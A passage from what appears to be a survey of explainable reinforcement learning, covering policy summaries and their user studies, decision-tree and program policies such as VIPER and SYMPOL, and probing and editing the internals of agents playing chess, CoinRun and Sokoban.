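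In this first experiment, the advantage over random clips was statistically significant for only one of the three pairs of agents. In a second experiment, with 48 people, it was significant for all three. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV was significantly better than the original for the two most similar agents, but not for the other pairs.

These results are good evidence that the clips reveal how skilled an agent is, but weaker evidence that viewers understood how the agents played, because a scoreboard would also have revealed skill. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy. For the middle pair in the first experiment, people chose more accurately with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but felt no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers may think a short summary is sufficient because they don't know what it leaves out.

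Huang and colleagues studied when a person should take control from an agent. In their first study, 72 people saw either a success rate or a few hand-picked critical states from Pong, some with a deliberate error. People trusted the agent much less if it took a wrong action in a critical state. Their trust ratings didn't fall significantly if a critical state was missing from the set, although such a gap could mean that the agent hadn't learned to recognise a danger. Almost half of those who had seen only correct behaviour still took control in critical states.

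Huang and colleagues' second study compared two driving policies, one trained for longer than the other. The policies crashed about equally often, once every 700 and once every 640 steps, but the less trained one failed in some simple traffic situations. To avoid showing near-duplicates, the researchers divided the most critical 10% of 10,000 steps into ten clusters and showed the most critical state from each. Sixty people saw these states, random states or a one-minute recording.

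Critical states helped people tell the two policies apart. Only the group that saw them took control significantly more often from the worse policy than from the better one, as a safety driver should. However, this group took control less often than the other groups from both policies, so critical states also made people more willing to leave the worse policy in charge.

Some researchers combine summaries with explanations of single decisions. Huber, Weitz and colleagues added saliency maps to HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos of Pac-Man agents. The videos helped people. The maps helped with some aspects of the agents' strategies but in most cases did not improve people's performance, perhaps partly because small highlighted areas are hard to follow in a video.

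In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) therefore used still images with bars for each type of reward. They trained agents with different priorities, such as speed or staying in the right-hand lane, and asked people to work out which of two rewards an agent valued more. After screening, 127 people took part in a highway study and 159 in a Pac-Man study. Participants saw either HIGHLIGHTS states or randomly sampled ones, with or without reward bars.

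The bars clearly helped in both studies. HIGHLIGHTS helped only in Pac-Man, and only for people without bars. Across all agents, adding HIGHLIGHTS to the bars made no significant difference, but it may have helped in two difficult cases in which an agent's priorities were close together:

| What participants saw | Correct, highway agent that preferred speed | Correct, Pac-Man agent that preferred ghosts |
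|---|---|---|
| Random clips | 18% | 12% |
| HIGHLIGHTS clips | 26% | 30% |
| Random states with reward bars | 44% | 20% |
| HIGHLIGHTS states with reward bars | 55% | 31% |

The margins of error are wide, at 41% to 69% for the 55% and 34% to 54% for the 44%, so the difference could be due to chance. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the task also favoured the bars, which directly show what each reward contributes. Someone asked to predict the next action might benefit more from a video.

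Compared with HIGHLIGHTS videos, the bars improved people's answers but not their confidence or satisfaction. In *The Impact of Different Summaries as Reinforcement Learning Explanations on Human Performance*, Pierson similarly found that some alternative explanations led to more correct answers about agents and their strategies, but that people's reported trust did not directly correlate with how well they did.

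This matters for the newest kind of summary, in which a language model describes the agent's behaviour in words. Admoni, Hallak and colleagues (2026) report in *From Actions to Words* that 75.5% of participants in a large study preferred these texts to summaries made of demonstrations, and that experts found the texts close to analyses written by people. The preference suggests that more people would be willing to use these summaries, but the earlier studies give reason to measure separately whether people understand the agent better.

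### Extreme moments and ordinary behaviour

The main objection to HIGHLIGHTS is that a selection of extreme moments misrepresents ordinary behaviour. Sequeira and Gervasio argue that its clips represent the agent's best performance, but in Amir and Amir's second experiment the summary of the least trained agent showed a ghost catching Pac-Man, and participants cited this when they chose the other agent. The objection applies whether or not the clips are flattering. The official wants to know why the robot often stops near people on pavements, where the gap between actions is about 1, and five clips of road crossings won't show any of those stops.

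Amir and Amir accept part of this criticism and recommend that summaries convey how likely each state is. Their results still show that important moments can be more informative than typical ones for judging skill. But in their highway study, Septon and colleagues found that people did about as well with randomly sampled states. They suspect that the highway allowed too few kinds of behaviour for the selection to matter.

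Neither experiment asked people to predict ordinary actions. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues did so in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019), using summaries optimised for prediction instead of importance. They considered two ways people might generalise from examples. In imitation learning, people expect the agent to do what it did in a similar example. In inverse reinforcement learning, they work out what the agent is trying to achieve and then plan as it would. For each method, an algorithm chose the examples from which a computer using that method could best reconstruct the policy.

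The 147 participants studied one summary and predicted nine actions in new states. One task was to choose drugs in a simulation of HIV treatment, with the disease disguised, and the other was to move across a grid of coloured squares:

| Task | Summary for imitation | Summary for inferring goals | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV treatment | 45% | 33% | 25% |
| Coloured grid | 38% | 37% | 20% |

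In the HIV task, 78% of people described looking for similar examples, and the summary designed for that approach worked better. In the grid task, people described varied approaches, and the choice of summary made no difference. Those who described inferring a goal predicted 66% of actions correctly, compared with 27% for those who described imitation, but they may have been more able or attentive.

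Lage and colleagues didn't test HIGHLIGHTS, so this doesn't show that it misleads people. But it does raise doubts that a few clips are enough to convey ordinary behaviour, or that an official who has seen five dramatic crossings would know what the robot does on a pavement. Even with examples chosen for the purpose, people got more than half of the predictions wrong, while a computer using the matching approach got between 67% and 100% right on the same test states.

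*I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that separate HIGHLIGHTS summaries may not help someone choose between two agents. The agents can look alike if they act similarly in their most important states, even if one is much better overall. If the summaries show different situations, viewers can't tell how one agent would have acted in the situations shown for the other. The paper proposes summarising the disagreements between the agents instead.

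*Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries* (2023) searches for scenarios in which two robots choose different actions and end up in different states. It measures how much the actions differ by the length of the difference between their vectors. If one robot sets speed and steering to (1.0, 0.2) and the other to (0.6, −0.1), the difference is (0.4, 0.3) and its length is √(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.5. Also comparing the end states helps exclude cases in which the robots steer differently for a moment but arrive at the same place.

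These summaries are better suited to comparing agents, but they exaggerate the differences. Two robots that agree in 99% of states will look very different in a video made from the remaining 1%. Viewers would need to know how often the robots disagree to judge how much the differences matter.

The same idea works for a single agent. Septon, Amitai and Amir (2023) show what the agent did alongside what would have followed from another action. In their user studies, people identified agents' preferences better when they had both these contrasting clips and reward decomposition than when they had only one of them. For the robot, one clip could show it stopping near a pedestrian and the other could show it driving on. Someone still has to choose that moment, and ranking by importance would not select it.

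The official may therefore need to request clips of a particular behaviour. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) presents ASQ-IT, a system that lets people query an agent's behaviour, and compares it with HIGHLIGHTS on a task in which users look for an agent's faults. The official could use such a system to ask for stops near people. But they would need some idea of what to look for before making the first query, so it would be sensible to begin with a summary that includes random clips as well as important ones, and to label each clip with how often the robot gets into similar situations.

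## Policies that people can read: built that way, or copied from a network

A summary shows the city official a few scenes and leaves the rest to guesswork. If the delivery robot's policy were a short list of rules, the official could look up what it does near people on pavements, even if no clip showed it there. Engineers can train such a policy directly or copy it from a network. Saulières counts works of both kinds by the form of the policy:

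| Form of the policy | Learned directly | Copied |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy of subtasks | 20 | – |
| Rules | 12 | 2 |
| Decision tree | 10 | 17 |
| Graph | 5 | 9 |
| Equation | 4 | 2 |
| Program | 3 | 5 |

(The last column adds up to 35, although the survey gives a total of 34.)

### Training a tree directly

A decision tree tests one feature at a time, for instance whether the nearest car is more than 20 metres away. Each answer leads to another test or to an action. Networks learn by gradient descent, which changes each parameter slightly in the direction that improves the result. This doesn't work for an ordinary tree, because moving the threshold from 20 metres to 20.1 usually changes nothing and otherwise switches the action abruptly, so there is no useful gradient to follow.

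Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, replaced each yes-or-no test with a gradual one:

μ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(β·x − φ))),

where x is the list of features, β holds a weight for each feature, φ is the threshold and α sets how steep the transition is. The tree mixes the results of its two branches in the proportions μ and 1 − μ. Every parameter now affects the output smoothly, so PPO can train the whole tree.

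Such a "soft" tree is hard to read because each test combines all the features and every branch contributes to every decision. Silva and colleagues therefore make the tree discrete after training. At each node, they keep only the feature with the largest weight and adjust the threshold to match, so that the test gives a yes-or-no result. At each leaf, they keep only the most probable action.

Suppose one node decides whether the robot crosses or waits. It uses a car's distance and speed, both on a scale from 0 to 1, with weights of 1 and −0.8, a threshold of 0.2 and a steepness of 5. For a car at distance 0.6 and speed 0.7, μ is 0.31, so the soft tree favours waiting. The discrete node ignores speed and uses only the distance. Since 0.6 is more than 0.2, the robot crosses.

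The returns in Silva and colleagues' four tasks show what this last step can cost (higher is better):

| Task | Network | Soft tree | Discrete tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a cart) | 500 | 500 | 499.5 |
| Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft gently) | 87.7 | 97.9 | −88 |
| Tracking wildfires with drones | −86.7 | −32.0 | −36.4 |
| StarCraft II mini-game | 6.6 | 6.6 | 4.2 |

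Converting the soft tree to a discrete one barely lowered performance in Cart Pole but ruined the Lunar Lander policy. In the wildfire task, the discrete tree still did much better than the network. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) reports another large loss in Pendulum, where the agent has to hold a pendulum upright. The soft tree scored −310 and its discrete version −1,343.

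Their own method, SYMPOL, avoids the conversion. It uses a discrete tree whenever the agent acts, and treats the tests as gradual only when it calculates how to improve them. People therefore read the same tree that the agent used in training. Training is less stable than with a network, because changing one test near the top can send many states down a different branch. SYMPOL compensates by collecting more and more experience between updates as training goes on.

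*Iterative Bounding MDPs* (Topin, Milani and colleagues, 2021) keeps the network during training and changes the task instead. Its method, CUSTARD, gives the policy only a lower and an upper bound for each feature, starting at 0 and 1, rather than the feature's value. At each step, the agent can either take an ordinary action or compare one feature with a value, which narrows that feature's bounds but incurs a small penalty.

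If the nearest car is at distance 0.3, for example, the robot might test whether the distance is more than 0.5. It isn't, so the upper bound drops to 0.5. A second test, at 0.25, raises the lower bound to 0.25. The bounds are now 0.25 and 0.5, and the robot waits. All bounds then reset to 0 and 1 for the next decision.

A policy that depends only on the answers to its own tests is a decision tree, even if a network computes it. To extract the tree, an algorithm gives the network the widest bounds and records its choice. If the network chooses an ordinary action, that action becomes a leaf. If it chooses a test, the algorithm repeats the procedure with the bounds implied by each possible answer. The resulting tree matches the policy exactly. The penalty discourages unnecessary tests.

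The disadvantage is that the agent has a harder problem to learn. With ten features and three possible test values for each, the robot has 30 additional actions, and a decision that used to take one step may take five. *Optimal Interpretability-Performance Trade-off of Classification Trees with Black-Box Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested CUSTARD on simple classification tasks. A version that stored and updated Q-values exactly in a table always found the best tree, but when a network estimated the Q-values, only some runs found it. The reformulated task therefore has the right solution, but it is hard to train a network to find it.

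*Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that CUSTARD relies on knowledge of the MDP, which is unavailable in most problems. This objection seems too strong, because Topin and colleagues describe CUSTARD as needing the highest and lowest value of each feature but not the transition probabilities.

### Equations and logic rules

Trees are awkward for decisions that depend on how features relate to one another. Suppose the robot can cross safely whenever a car's distance is more than three times its speed. On a chart of distance against speed, the boundary between safe and unsafe is a sloping line. A tree can only approximate that line with a staircase of tests, but a single equation can express it.

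Landajuela and colleagues learn policies as algebraic expressions. Hein and colleagues find such expressions with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines the best candidates. Milani and colleagues point out that these expressions can represent complex functions, but that some readable forms take more effort to get used to.

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, print a simple policy of this kind for Mountain Car. It calculates a score for each action from the car's position p and velocity v, and takes the action with the highest score:

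- push left: 0.969p − 30.830v + 0.575
- don't push: −0.205p + 22.592v − 0.63
- push right: −0.763p + 8.237v + 0.054

At position −0.5 with a velocity of 0.02, the scores are −0.53, −0.08 and 0.60, so the car pushes right. With a velocity of −0.02, they are 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, so it pushes left. Both times it pushes in the direction it is already moving, which builds up speed. SYMPOL's tree for a version of the same task shows this rule directly: accelerate left if the velocity is negative and right if it is positive. The three formulas are short, but most people would have to try some numbers to discover the rule.

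Logic policies consist of rules about objects and their relations, such as "wait if there is a car that is close and approaching". One such rule covers any number of cars, whereas a tree over a fixed list of features needs separate tests for each car. Some logic policies, including those of Zhang and colleagues, can be trained by gradient descent. Another method, NUDGE, uses a trained network to guide the search for rules. Marton and colleagues consider trees more flexible because trees can compare numbers with thresholds. Someone would have to define "close" before the example rule could be used.

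### Readable states and rewards

A rule is only as clear as the features it mentions. "If pixel 3,112 is darker than 0.4, turn left" is short, but a reader can't learn from it why the policy turns left. Researchers therefore usually give readable policies a description of objects instead of an image. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) reduced the Pong screen to seven numbers, including the position and velocity of the ball. Silva and colleagues used 37 numbers for their StarCraft II task.

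In these games, researchers can design the list of objects by hand. A robot on a real street needs software that finds the objects in its camera images. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes several networks that do this for games. But people can't read such a network. If it overlooks a cyclist, the robot will apply its rules correctly to an incomplete list and drive on, and reading the rules won't reveal the fault.

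Rewards can be readable too. A reward machine is a diagram of stages in which events move the agent from one stage to the next, and each move can earn a reward. The robot's stages might be "no parcel", "parcel loaded" and "parcel delivered". Reaching a customer's door would earn a reward only in the second stage. People can read the diagram to see what the robot is supposed to do and in what order. It looks like the state machines that researchers extract from recurrent networks, but a designer writes it before training.

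### VIPER: copying a network into a tree

Bastani and colleagues' VIPER, which fits trees to a network's choices, works in rounds:

1. Run the network and record the states it gets into.
2. Label each state with the action the network would take there, and add it to the states from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a training set from this collection, choosing each state with a probability proportional to V(s) − min Q(s, a).
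4. Fit a decision tree to the training set.
5. Run the new tree, record the states it gets into, and return to step 2.
6. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the best tree. For Pong, VIPER used 80 rounds with ten runs each.

Running the tree in step 5 matters because a copy makes mistakes. An inaccurate tree might steer the robot towards the edge of the pavement, where the network never goes. The network's own runs contain no example of how to get back, but the network can still label that state once the tree reaches it. Kohler and colleagues compared both approaches on simple control tasks and simulated robots, and found that copies that learned only from the network's own runs did worse.

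The weights in step 3 give the tree more training examples of the decisions that matter most. The robot's weights are 18 on the road and 1 on the pavement, so if the collection has equal numbers of road and pavement states, about 95% of the training set will be road states.

For a greedy policy, which always takes the action with the highest Q-value, the weight equals HIGHLIGHTS's importance score, max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a). If the policy is partly random, the two numbers differ. A robot that goes forward 97% of the time and left 3% has V = 0.97 × 8 + 0.03 × 6 = 7.94 on the road, so the weight is 17.94.

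VIPER bases the weight on the worst possible mistake, so turning left on the road, which would lose only 2 points, gets the same weight as stopping, which would lose 18. Many networks don't provide Q-values, and for those VIPER uses the logarithm of each action's probability instead. The weight then depends on how unlikely the network is to take an action, which isn't necessarily a good guide to how much return the action would lose.

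Weighting makes the trees much smaller. VIPER needed a tree with 769 nodes (tests and leaves together) to get a perfect score of 21 in Pong, while a similar method without weights needed 7,967. For a score of 20, VIPER needed 127 nodes and the other method 3,459. According to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023), VIPER's trees still don't have the best possible balance of size and performance.

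### Copying a network into a program

PIRL, which produced the racing-car program, also imitates a network. It searches among programs similar to its current one for a program whose outputs are closer to the network's on a selected set of states.

A program can calculate its output, which helps with continuous actions such as steering. The instruction "steer by half the distance to the centre of the lane" covers every distance. An ordinary tree has one fixed steering angle per leaf, so it would need many leaves to approximate this instruction.

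A local search can miss a much better program that looks very different from the current one. Bastani and colleagues report that networks did better than programs found this way even in Cart Pole, where a tree with a single test got a perfect score in their own experiment.

### Does readability cost performance?

The evidence includes both large losses and gains. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) copied trained networks for ten tasks into trees with up to 1,024 leaves. The table compares some of their results with those for SYMPOL and VIPER. Half-cheetah and Walker2d are simulated robots that have to run or walk, and LavaGap is a grid with lava to avoid.

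| Task | Readable policy | Its return | Network's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | SYMPOL | 500 | 500 |
| Lunar Lander | SYMPOL | −57 | 241 |
| LavaGap | SYMPOL | 0.953 | 0.760 |
| Pong | VIPER, 769 nodes | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah | VIPER, 9,757 nodes | 4,014 | 4,189 |
| Half-cheetah | Ringer and Tokic | 5,023 | 8,898 |
| Walker2d | Ringer and Tokic | 1,815 | 3,917 |
| Lunar Lander | Ringer and Tokic | 233 | 149 |

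The two Lunar Lander results look contradictory, but the trees differed in size. SYMPOL's trees averaged only about 50 nodes across its tasks, while Ringer and Tokic allowed up to 1,024 leaves. Ringer and Tokic's network was also weak, scoring below the return of 200 that counts as solving the task. They suggest that the network overfitted and the simpler tree generalized better. Whatever the reason, beating a poor network doesn't show that a policy can be made readable without losing performance.

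Comparisons with a single network can mislead in the other direction too. VIPER's half-cheetah tree kept 96% of its network's return, compared with 56% for Ringer and Tokic's. But the second tree had the higher return, with at most 2,047 nodes instead of 9,757, because it copied a much better network. (The two studies may also have used different versions of the task.)

SYMPOL did best in grid worlds, where features are categories such as "lava" or "wall". Marton and colleagues think it may be less suitable for physical tasks. Lunar Lander fits this view, because a safe landing depends on combinations of height, speed and angle. In LavaGap, a soft tree also scored 0.953, so the network's lower score may be due more to how that network was trained than to any advantage of readable policies. In *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, a tree method beat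 the networks in 4 of 17 environments.

Kohler and colleagues made the broadest comparison, copying existing networks into about 40,000 simpler policies, which were trees, linear formulas, trees that test combinations of features, or very small networks. No form was best on every task. A small network best balanced readability and performance in Lunar Lander, and a tree did in Pong.

None of the copies solved Seaquest, for which the agent receives 180 features. Of the task properties that Kohler and colleagues examined, the number of features best predicted how readable a good policy could be. But only about 400 of the copies were for Atari games, and the trees were small, so Seaquest may still have a readable solution that this search missed.

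Ringer and Tokic also tried to shrink their trees. Their algorithm removes the nodes that the agent uses least, runs the tree again, and restores them if the return drops too far. The check is necessary because rarely used nodes can be vital. For example, a robot that spends nearly all day on pavements seldom uses its rules for roads, but it still needs them.

In a version of Lunar Lander, this cut a tree from 1,024 leaves to 32, while the average return fell from 237 to 206. An intermediate tree with 120 leaves scored only 155. The returns varied widely between runs, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but much of the original tree seems to have been unnecessary.

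In the results so far, readable policies perform worse in some cases but not all. The loss tends to be small when only a few features matter and an engineer can accept a fairly large tree. Someone would have to measure the loss for a robot on a busy street.

### Does a copy explain the original?

Milani and colleagues object that an explanation based on a surrogate describes the approximation and not the original policy. This objection applies to every copy in the table. They add that a copy learns only from the states that came up during imitation, so it may not cope with new situations. *SPOT* (2025) makes a similar argument for readable policies, that explanations added to an unreadable network can be incomplete or misleading. Its tree-learning method is unrelated to Gozlan and Goldman's SPOT.

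Bastani and colleagues copied a network that played a simplified version of Pong into a tree with 31 nodes. Both achieved the maximum score in 50 test games. But a formal check of the tree found a situation near the edge of the screen in which the paddle moved back and forth and could miss the ball. The original network didn't fail in that situation, so someone who used the tree to explain the network would have wrongly reported this fault.

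Equal scores therefore don't show that a copy is faithful, and a higher score is even more reason to doubt it. Ringer and Tokic's Lunar Lander tree scored 233 while its network scored 149, so the two must have behaved differently in some way that affected the score. That difference makes the tree a doubtful account of how the network flies, even though the tree performs better.

The usual reply is to let the copy control the agent, so that it no longer has to match the network. Bastani and colleagues did this, which made the flaw in their tree a flaw in the agent. But they could see which rule caused it, and they added a node with a safer action. They then checked the repaired tree and proved that it never loses.

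Replacing a network with a readable copy works only if the copy performs well enough to use. Few engineers would replace a Walker2d network with a tree that gets less than half its return. Replacement also doesn't help a company explain what its robot did last week, because that requires an explanation of the network that was in control at the time. The company can still use a tree to find cases worth examining, as long as it checks what the network does in each one.

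The question does not arise for SYMPOL and CUSTARD, because they train the tree itself as the policy. If a directly trained tree performs as well as a copy, there is little reason to prefer the copy. Copying is still useful where direct training fails or a good network already exists.

### When a tree stops being readable

People may be able to trace a single decision in a tree that is too long to read as a whole, so Kohler and colleagues measure these two kinds of readability separately. They translate every policy into plain step-by-step code, then use the time needed to compute one action as a proxy for how easy a decision is to trace, and the length of the code as a proxy for how easy the whole policy is to read. Trees were more readable than networks when measured by computation time, but a small network could be more readable than a tree with a similar number of parameters when measured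 by code length.

These measures take little computation, and Kohler and colleagues show that they agree with some findings from earlier user studies. But a computer's running time is only loosely related to human understanding. Ringer and Tokic count a tree's leaves instead, but acknowledge that a larger tree with clear features may be easier to understand than a smaller one with obscure features.

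Tests with people are rare. Silva and colleagues gave 15 participants a tree, a list of rules and a network for Cart Pole, and asked them to work out the policy's action in five states. Participants were faster with the tree and the list and rated both as more usable. The researchers had simplified the network's weights to spare people the arithmetic, and participants who later saw the full network said they would have given up on it.

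This is convincing evidence that people can trace a small tree more easily than a network. The study compared ratings and times, not how often people were right. It didn't include trees with hundreds of nodes or test whether anyone understood the whole policy. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* argues that people can't work through VIPER's deep trees at all. No study here establishes how large a tree can get before people lose track, and that size probably depends on the features and on what the reader wants to know.

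A small tree can reveal what an agent has learned. Marton and colleagues trained SYMPOL in DistShift, a grid world where the agent must reach a goal without stepping into lava. The agent solved the task every time, but its tree contained no rule about finding the goal. It had learned to follow the wall and avoid the lava, which was enough because the goal was always in the same corner. When the researchers moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. They then trained a new tree with random positions, and it learned to look for the goal.

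Readability helped the researchers notice the fault before they had designed a test for it. It didn't prevent the fault, since networks trained on the same task failed in the same way. The researchers already knew that the environment was meant to expose this kind of mistake, however, and a reader without that hint might have missed the fault.

A tree too large to read can still be useful, because software can check it. Bastani and colleagues calculated how much the input could change before their 769-node Pong tree would choose a different action. This took under three seconds for each of five states. A similar check on a network took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of the states and hadn't finished after an hour for the fifth. Kohler and colleagues caution that the two checks used different software, so the times aren't strictly comparable.

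## Explanations from inside the network and from the training data

A decision tree trained to imitate a network may misrepresent it, and for some tasks nobody has yet trained a readable policy that performs well. An engineer can instead examine the numbers the network computes when choosing an action, or trace its behaviour back to the experiences it learned from. Most of the surveys cover both approaches only briefly.

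### Probing a network's activations

Between its input and its output, a network computes thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple classifier or formula that someone trains to predict something from these numbers. To find out whether the delivery robot's network registers approaching cars, an engineer could record its activations in many states, label each state "car" or "no car", and fit

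P(car) = σ(w · h + b),

where h is the list of activations, w holds a weight for each, b is a constant and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). With activations of (0.8, 0.1), weights of (3, −1) and b = −1, the sum is 1.3 and the probe puts the probability of a car at 79%. Researchers keep probes simple because a powerful one could work out the answer itself, even if the network had never done so.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, probed AlphaZero, which had learned chess only by playing against itself, to find out whether it had arrived at concepts that people use. Some of the concepts came from the evaluation function of Stockfish, another chess program, and 116 were their own, such as forks and pins. They trained probes on each of the network's 20 layers at many points as AlphaZero trained. As controls, they trained the same kind of probe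 on the raw board and trained others to predict random numbers.

Many chess concepts were easier to predict from AlphaZero's activations than from the board, so the network had computed information relevant to them. The concepts also helped predict AlphaZero's estimate of who would win. Early in training, the number and value of the pieces mattered most, while king safety and mobility became important later.

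McGrath and colleagues stress that their probes measure correlation, not causation. For example, a probe might detect a car's colour from a driving robot's activations even though the colour has no effect on how the robot drives.

Probes also find only concepts that someone thought to test. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) looked for ideas in AlphaZero that human players lack. The researchers searched its activations for directions associated with particular plans, then kept those that another AI system could learn from and that contained information missing from human games. In one example, most players would capture with a rook, but AlphaZero moved its queen to begin regrouping on the other side of the board.

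After four leading grandmasters studied examples of such concepts, they chose AlphaZero's moves more often. This suggests that people can learn some of what the network represents, but the sample is tiny, and some of the improvement may come from practice with the puzzles.

### Blinding an agent to one kind of object

To find out whether a network uses what a probe detects, researchers change the activations, or the weights that act on them, and observe what the agent does.

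In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues studied a network trained to play CoinRun, a game with randomly generated levels in which the player jumps over obstacles to reach a coin. They identified directions in one layer's activations that corresponded to objects such as coins and buzzsaws, and measured how each affected the network's estimate of its chance of finishing the level. This explained some odd estimates. At one point the estimate fell from 94% to 85% for a single step, mainly because the network misidentified the crouching player as a buzzsaw.

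They then edited the weights to remove one direction v from the activations h before the next layer received them:

h′ = h − [(h · v) / (v · v)] v.

If v is (1, 0), for example, activations of (3, 2) become (0, 2). The table shows how often the agents failed because of each hazard, over 10,000 levels per agent:

| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
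| Edited to ignore buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Edited to ignore enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The edits had the predicted effects and left the agents' other abilities largely intact. (Enemies can change direction, which may explain the last figure in the third row.) These results are much better evidence for the analysis than a plausible picture would be. But the analysis must have missed other ways the network detected buzzsaws, because the edited agent in the last row hit far fewer of them than an agent that couldn't see them.

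Hilton and colleagues also found that the method depended on varied training. They trained agents on different numbers of levels, and two researchers judged what share of each network's main features made sense. The average was 20% for agents trained on 100 levels and 84% for agents trained on 100,000. The judgements were subjective and the raters could partly guess which agent they were looking at, so Hilton and colleagues consider the link between diversity and interpretability "highly unproven".

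### Reading and changing a plan

In Sokoban, a puzzle game, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Several studies examine an agent called DRC, which learned the game through reinforcement learning without an explicit model of what its moves would do. It solves more levels if researchers make it wait before its first move, which suggests that it uses the time to plan.

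Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict, for each square, which way the agent would next push a box off it, if at all. Other probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square. Each probe received only one layer's 32 activations for that square, yet did far better than a probe given the raw board. Drawn as arrows, the predictions form routes from boxes to targets, and the routes become more accurate while the agent waits.

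To test whether the agent follows these routes, Bush's group designed levels with a short route and a long one. Each answer a probe can give has its own list of weights, and adding that list to a square's activations pushes the network towards representing that answer there. They added "never" along the short route and the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the agent, which normally takes the short route, solved the level by the long one:

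| Route changed | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own, trained probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's own, random probes | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| A box's, trained probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| A box's, random probes | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random changes of similar size also succeeded fairly often, which makes the 56.2% less impressive. They may have worked because any disturbance on the short route can send the agent the other way.

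*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) shows that a probe can predict a concept well even when changing the related activations rarely changes the agent's action as intended. The probe for box directions had an F1 score of 86%, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Changing the activations to alter the probe's answer changed the agent's action as intended in 49% of cases. A probe for which box the agent would push next scored 74%, but the corresponding intervention worked in only 5.5% of cases. The agent may still use this second concept, because the researchers changed the activations for only one square at a time and the rest of the network may have contained contradictory information.

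The same study explains why the agent sometimes walks in circles before it pushes a box, a habit that looks like a fault. The agent's internal plan changes 60% faster during these circles than at other times, so circling seems to give it more time to compute. A saliency map of one frame could hardly have revealed this.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) found the plan without a probe. The network's memory consists of 96 channels, each a grid in the shape of the board. In some channels, for instance, high activation at a square means that a box there will move right. The researchers classified 59 channels as holding parts of the agent's path. Erasing what these 59 channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels reduced it by 41.3%,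 so the difference isn't just due to the number of channels.

They also worked out how the weights build the plan. Some weights extend a route forward from a box and others extend it backward from a target, a few squares at a time. Walls produce negative values, which travel back along the route and erase it. If two routes compete, the stronger one suppresses the weaker, but both stayed active when the researchers removed the connections between the channels for "down" and "right". Multiplying the route-extending weights by 1.4 helped the agent keep longer routes stable, and it solved a 40 × 40 level after training only on 10 × 10 levels.

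These results help to settle a disagreement. Bush's group had concluded that the agent searches from both ends, while the 2024 study tentatively doubted that it searches at all, because it found no sign that the agent assigned a value to each plan. The later analysis supports the group's conclusion and suggests that the strength of the activations partly serves as a value.

It also corrects the obvious explanation for why the agent takes the shorter route. The agent usually does so because the two halves of a short route meet sooner, and the researchers could use this to make it take the longer one. The agent loses 0.1 in reward at every step, which suggests that it is trying to save steps, but the path channels don't record this penalty.

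This is probably as close as anyone has come to explaining how a trained agent of this size makes decisions, but Sokoban suits the method unusually well. The network has only 1.29 million parameters, and its memory has the same layout as the board. Even so, 21 channels remained difficult to interpret. A robot's camera image changes whenever the robot turns, so an engineer couldn't expect each place on the street to match a fixed position in the network.

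### Sparse autoencoders

In many networks, a single activation responds to several unrelated things, and information about one thing is spread over many activations. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It is a second network that turns the activations h into a longer list f, most of whose entries are zero, and then reconstructs h from f. Its training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|,

where ĥ is the reconstruction and λ sets the price of each active entry. The first term keeps the information and the second forces the autoencoder to describe each state with few entries. With luck, one entry of the robot's list would be active only when there is a cyclist. People still have to work out what each entry means, and whatever the reconstruction loses stays unexplained.

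Demircan and colleagues applied this method to language models that learn from rewards in their prompt. Such a model uses a record of earlier choices and their rewards to pick the next action. Its weights don't change, but its choices can improve as the record grows. Cheng and colleagues report that the study examined how the model approximates Q-learning. The key quantity is the temporal-difference error, the part in square brackets in the Q-learning rule, which measures how far a new experience departs from the current estimate.

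A researcher can calculate this error after each reward with an ordinary Q-learning program, then look for an entry of f that rises and falls with it. As with a probe, a match is only a correlation. To test whether the model uses the entry, the researcher can suppress it and check whether the model's choices get worse.

### Which experiences shaped the behaviour

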